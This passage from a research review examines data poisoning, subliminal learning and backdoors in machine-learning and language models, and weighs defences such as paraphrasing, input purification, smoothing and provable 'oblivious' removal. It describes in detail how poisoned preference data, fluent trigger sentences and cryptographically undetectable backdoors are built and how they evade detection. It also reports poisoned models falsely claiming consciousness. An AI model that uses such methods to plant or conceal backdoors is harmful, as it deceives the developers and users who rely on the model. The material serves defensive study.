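The informed judge caught a few such choices. Asked to recommend a film, the pro-Catholic teacher chose *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries. Asked for a word to rhyme with "fire" and "spire", it chose "choir". The pro-Stalin teacher made up the password "Vostok77", and the pro-UK teacher gave "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid. A faithful paraphraser would keep all of these, because they are the content of the answer, not its wording.

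Removing the examples that the judge flagged didn't help much, so most of the signal must be somewhere else. It could consist of many weaker hints of the same kind. Suppose someone guessing whether an answer came from a biased teacher would be right 52% of the time instead of 50%. That is too little evidence to justify removing any single answer. But over 10,000 answers, the expected number of correct guesses would be 5,200 instead of 5,000, a difference of four standard deviations. Training can add up weak evidence in a similar way, just as the faint changes in the DiffPure calculation added up over thousands of pixels.

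The trained classifier's results support this. It sorted single examples into five groups (clean or one of the four poisons) with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. So an individual answer carries only a little information about the teacher's bias.

Another line of work, on what its authors call log-linearity, shows that an attacker doesn't even need to write the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the method, which starts from an existing dataset of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each pair, the attacker calculates

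score = log(p₊ / p₋) with the biasing prompt − log(p₊ / p₋) without it

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that a model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is normally twice as probable as the rejected one, but six times as probable when the model has instructions to love owls, the score is log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. The attacker keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, after adjusting for length. Training on them gives a student the trait, even if it is a different model from the one that did the scoring.

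This attack works through the attacker's choice of which examples to keep, so paraphrasing each example would leave the selection unchanged. Paraphrasing would probably lower some of the scores, since they depend partly on wording, but I know of no reason to expect it to remove the bias completely. The same paper offers a different kind of defence, SALVE, which searches for a prompt that would explain the data. The prompts it recovered from the selected pairs reflected the hidden trait, while those from randomly chosen pairs did not. This could help a defender decide what to test for, although the result is for preference data, not Phantom Transfer.

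Paraphrasing might work better against ordinary subliminal learning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports further evidence that the signal in ordinary subliminal learning is concentrated in a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different biases would have chosen different tokens. Finding them requires access to those other teachers, which a real defender is unlikely to have. A paraphraser would replace many of these tokens in text without having to locate them, but it can't reword a list of numbers.

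The paraphraser also has to be trustworthy. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning works even when a biased teacher only paraphrases an existing dataset, as long as the student is the same model. A defender who cleans the data with a tampered model could therefore add a preference to it, much as a sabotaged image purifier can let attacks through.

### Poison that depends on exact words

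Poison is much easier to remove by paraphrasing when it is a particular word. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* (2025) studies training sets in which a token appears together with a certain label, either by accident or because an attacker put it there. One such token per prompt was enough to steer models fine-tuned with LoRA. Paraphrasing was a partial defence against the easier versions of this attack. This fits the BenchDoor experiment described earlier, in which rewriting removed every rare-word trigger.

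An attacker can also spread the poison over a whole sentence without using any odd words. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, wanted a classifier to label as positive any review that mentions James Bond. They started with negative sentences that contained the name but were labeled "positive". Then they replaced one token at a time, choosing replacements that kept the sentence fluent, moved it away from the name and preserved its effect on training. One result was "The micromanagement from Alberta creates endless conflict."

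With 50 poisoned sentences among more than 67,000 normal training examples, the attack succeeded 93.5% of the time on the RoBERTa model. It still succeeded 88.1% of the time after five defences had removed every poisoned sentence they could find. None of the five defences retrained the model on paraphrased text.

Paraphrasing would probably work well here because, as Xue and colleagues explain, the effect depends on the exact combination and order of the tokens. The same sentences succeeded only 5.5% of the time on BERT, which divides text into tokens differently. A reworded sentence would keep its wrong label, but 50 wrong labels in 67,000 would do little harm. An attacker who expected paraphrasing could try to find sentences that still work after rewording, but it's unclear how hard that would be.

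### How much poison the attack needs

These two attacks also differ in how much of the training data the attacker has to control. Nearly all of the Phantom Transfer results come from fully poisoned datasets, and the triggered version used a dataset that was half poisoned. Adding clean data weakens the attack. Its strength depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000.

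Souly and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion for another kind of attack. About 250 poisoned samples were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger word, and that number stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. A commenter on the follow-up post suggested a plausible reason for the difference. Clean examples don't contain the rare trigger word, so training on them doesn't affect how the model responds to it, whereas every neutral answer in the dataset weakens a general preference for Reagan.

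If 250 intact examples are enough for the attack to work and the attacker has planted 1,000, the paraphraser has to spoil more than three quarters of them. Against a general preference, weakening every example a little may help, and mixing in clean data also helps. But mixing requires plenty of trusted data, and a defender who has enough of it may not need the suspicious dataset at all.

The setting is narrow in other ways too. The attack suits datasets meant to teach short answers, and students trained on the poisoned data wrote about 30 characters in reply to questions that had previously drawn around 300 or more. The researchers trained their open models with LoRA, which ordinary subliminal learning seems to require, so it's unclear whether Phantom Transfer survives full fine-tuning. They also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

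The targets were mostly preferences, which may be easier to plant than a complicated behaviour. Draganov and colleagues also extended the method to a model's claims about itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples, a Llama model claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers, compared with 16% after clean training, and claimed superior intelligence in 100%, compared with 10%. These experiments did not include paraphrasing, and the researchers did not test whether the method could make a model write worse code, for example.

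## Removing a backdoor without finding it: what can be proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company plants a backdoor in it. The bank can measure the model's accuracy but has no practical way to detect the backdoor. The company then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

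If detection can fail completely, a defence that works without it is much more attractive. Regeneration is one such defence, but the evidence for it is mostly experimental. There is separate theoretical work on when removal without detection is guaranteed to succeed.

### Two backdoors that tests can't find

One of the 2022 constructions uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. However, someone who reads the weights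 may notice the checker.

The other construction also hides the backdoor from people who read the weights. It applies to a simple network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, which hides a secret pattern, and does everything else honestly. Adding the pattern to an input flips the model's answer. Telling the two kinds of random numbers apart would require solving problems that modern encryption relies on being hard. A customer could supply the training data, verify every step of the training and still miss the backdoor, unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

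An undetectable backdoor may still be easy to disable. Changing one bit of a signature normally makes it invalid, so a purifier that slightly redraws the input would probably disable the signature backdoor by accident. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the attacker can add an error-correcting code, so that the signature survives any change much smaller than the trigger. They also show how to convert any network into one of similar size that further training does not change.

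### Correcting a program without finding its errors

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defense builds on random self-reducibility, a property that lets a function's value at any input be computed from its values at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to 1980s work on encryption, and later researchers used it to correct faulty programs.

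Take a program that adds and subtracts numbers below 1,000 and keeps only the last three digits of the result. It gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user wants to know 314 + 251 but can't tell whether this is one of the bad questions. The user picks a random number, say 842, and asks three other questions:

1. What is 314 + 842? The program answers 156, the last three digits of 1,156.
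2. What is 251 − 842? The program answers 409, which is −591 plus 1,000.
3. What is 156 + 409? The program answers 565, which is correct.

The random number cancels out because the user added it once and subtracted it once. Each of the three questions has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so the whole run fails at most about 45% of the time. If the errors are independent, the failure rate is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%.

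A single run is therefore less reliable than asking the program directly. But if 314 + 251 is a bad question, asking it again gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas each new random number leads to different questions. The user can repeat the process and take the majority answer:

| Runs | Majority wrong, if each run fails 45% of the time | Majority wrong, if each run fails 39% of the time |
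|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 39% |
| 101 | 16% | 1% |
| 1,001 | 0.07% | Less than one in a billion |

*These figures assume the worst case, in which all the failed runs agree on the same wrong answer.*

This works because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt only the 1,000 pairs that add up to 565, because the two numbers in the third question always have that total, whatever random number the user picks. Those pairs are 0.1% of the million possible additions, but corrupting them makes practically every run fail. A defence against attackers has to use questions that each look completely random on their own.

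### Carrying the idea over to a model

Suppose a model predicts a number from n input values, and the true answers are nearly linear. Along any straight line through the space of inputs, the true answer then rises or falls at a constant rate, so its values at two points determine its value at a third. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use this to check the answer for an input x* that the attacker may have chosen:

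1. Pick a random input x.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the allowed range, and pick a second input x′ on that line. The method favours points far from x*, by exactly the amount needed to make x′ uniformly random too.
3. Ask the model about x and x′, and extend the trend back to x*.
4. Repeat this many times, discard pairs whose distances from x* are too similar, and take the median.

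If r and r′ are the distances of x and x′ from x*, and f is the model, each estimate is

(1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), where λ = r / (r − r′)

For example, if the model gives 4.7 at distance 0.9 and 3.8 at distance 0.6, λ is 3 and the estimate for x* is −2 × 4.7 + 3 × 3.8 = 2.0. The method never uses the model's answer for x*. An attacker who has corrupted 1% of all inputs can spoil a given query only 1% of the time, wherever those inputs are. Discarding pairs raises the share of bad estimates, but the proof shows that it stays below a third, so the median is still reliable.

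However, this method magnifies small errors. If the model's answer in the example were 0.1 too high at one point and 0.1 too low at the other, the estimate would be off by 0.5. The problem gets worse as each input contains more values, because random points then tend to lie at almost the same distance from x*. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the truth only if the model's error is at most δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the model's error on those inputs could be at most about 1/61,000 of the error the defender will accept in the answer.

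In a refined version, the error grows roughly as n^0.9 instead of n, a reduction of only about a factor of two for 3,072 values. The refined version also stops the attacker from pushing the answer systematically in one direction, but it needs some trusted labelled data.

### What the proof promises

For each distribution of real data, the security definition has the defender choose a standard for an acceptable clean model, such as one from an honest training run. This standard doesn't depend on the supplied model. The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same as the standard, whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies. The resulting model can still be wrong on some inputs, as honestly trained models are, but the attacker can't choose those inputs.

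The defender can check the supplied model's average accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples. The only thing to take on trust is that the real data belong to a suitable class. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three:

| True labels are close to | How the defence works | Advantage over training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Two points on a line through the input | The number of queries doesn't grow with n |
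| A polynomial of degree d | d + 1 points on such a line | The number of queries grows only with d |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function | Finds the important input combinations, then measures their weights again | Much less computing time for some functions, such as shallow decision trees |

For polynomials, errors grow much faster. With 3,072 input values and degree 2, the constants in the proof require a model about four trillion times as accurate as the final answer. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, at least for a closely related, stricter goal.

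The Fourier-heavy case applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its non-zero weights is tiny. The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then discards the model and estimates the weights of those parities from trusted data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker can barely influence the result. But the model must again be very accurate. For a six-question decision tree, the proof requires a model that is wrong on at most about 7 inputs in a million.

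No method of this kind can work for every distribution and still beat training a new model, which a defender with enough labelled data could always do. Querying the suspect model helps only if its answer for one input gives information about others. If the true labels were assigned at random, each query would reveal only one of them, just as a labelled example would. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also derive a more general limit from a 2009 result by Feldman.

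### The trouble with staying near the input

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, also works without detecting anything. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a version for backdoored models. Averaging over a distance σ protects against triggers much smaller than σ, but an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues go further and say that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious trainer. Smoothing assumes that the model is right about most inputs near x*. A malicious trainer can control the answer for x* by corrupting the answers throughout its neighbourhood, and tests of average accuracy won't detect this because the neighbourhood is such a small part of the space. For instance, halving the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷². The 2022 paper proves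 that smoothing gives very similar inputs similar answers, but all of those answers can be wrong.

Purification also stays near the input. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to misread one particular stop sign, at one crossing, with no sticker on it. The attacker trains the classifier to answer "speed limit" for every picture that resembles that sign, including noisy, blurred and redrawn versions. A faithful purifier will return one of those pictures, and the classifier will still misread it. A majority vote over several purified copies doesn't help, because they all resemble the sign. In a similar case with text, an image generator's backdoor responded to all 100 rewordings of the attacker's scene.

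The analogy with smoothing is loose because smoothing only adds noise, whereas a purifier also moves the picture towards images that are likely under its generative model. Removing a sticker from a stop sign can change the picture a lot, but the result is an ordinary stop sign. The attacker can't corrupt the model's behaviour on pictures close to ordinary stop signs without ruining clean accuracy. So the argument applies only to triggers that the purifier preserves, and the experiments show that purifiers remove many common triggers. It still rules out any guarantee against an attacker who trained the model if the defence only averages over faithful copies of the input, however many it uses.

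The proven alternative is hard to apply to pictures. It would require computing a stop sign's label from the labels of unrelated random pictures, and nobody knows a rule that connects them. The theorems for linear functions and polynomials also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed range. Almost every picture drawn that way would look like static, and a road-sign classifier's accuracy on static is meaningless.

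### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different problem, in which the defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a single input from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces the honest model with one that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all except a share ε of inputs.
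4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole model. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases indistinguishable.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by relearning the model. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new function from them and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs the attacker changed. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has only an 18% chance of including one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

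This succeeds almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models of the given kind can label in every possible combination. Oddly, an attacker who changes fewer answers is easier to catch, because a model that is normal everywhere except at one point is unusual. But large neural networks can have an enormous VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely narrow backdoors.

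Real defenders also have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that is efficiently learnable. No efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, assuming attackers can obfuscate code so well that two programs with the same behaviour look alike.

Defence can also be much easier than learning. In a decision tree with evenly distributed yes-or-no inputs, only about one input in a million reaches a particular endpoint 20 questions deep. An attacker who may change the tree's output on very few inputs has to use a trigger that reaches such a deep endpoint, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches too deep an endpoint, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

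In their 2024 papers, Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the data distribution but not the trigger, while Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the distribution. The second assumption fits the road-sign example better, because whoever plants the backdoor also picks the sticker.

### Newer attacks and missing tests

No published work seems to have tested the 2024 removal method on a realistic model. Its developers call their results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data have the necessary structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* may offer a way forward, as it describes software that automatically searches for self-correcting rules and then verifies them. However, the software looks for these rules in programs, and a picture classifier may not have any.

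*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built the signature backdoor into image classifiers, which took considerable computation, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implemented the one hidden in random numbers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the second backdoor: someone without the secret pattern can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the backdoor provides.

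Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deeper networks if the first layer is random and frozen and the later layers meet certain conditions. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even unlimited computing power would barely help anyone distinguish the backdoored model from one without the backdoor.

The proofs are weaker for the networks people normally use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers pre-trained image classifiers, but it compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights also have random noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that clean models don't naturally have this added noise. They planted backdoors in two standard kinds of image classifier, and they conjecture but do not prove that these are undetectable. Five existing defences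 failed to neutralise the backdoors without making the models useless. None of the five purified the input, an obvious next test because the trigger is a computed pattern added to the picture.

Attackers who can only poison data are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training a model to respond to a trigger means teaching it the rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted this reconstruction. The defender still has to obtain triggered inputs, and the result doesn't cover poison hidden in optimised training inputs. The proof also doesn't address removing the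 backdoor, which Kaneko distinguishes from reconstructing the rule.

A defender can sometimes find the trigger without any examples of it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, calculated from a language model's weights, that identified the trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But an attacker who included the same statistic in the training objective could keep it from revealing the trigger without weakening the backdoor.
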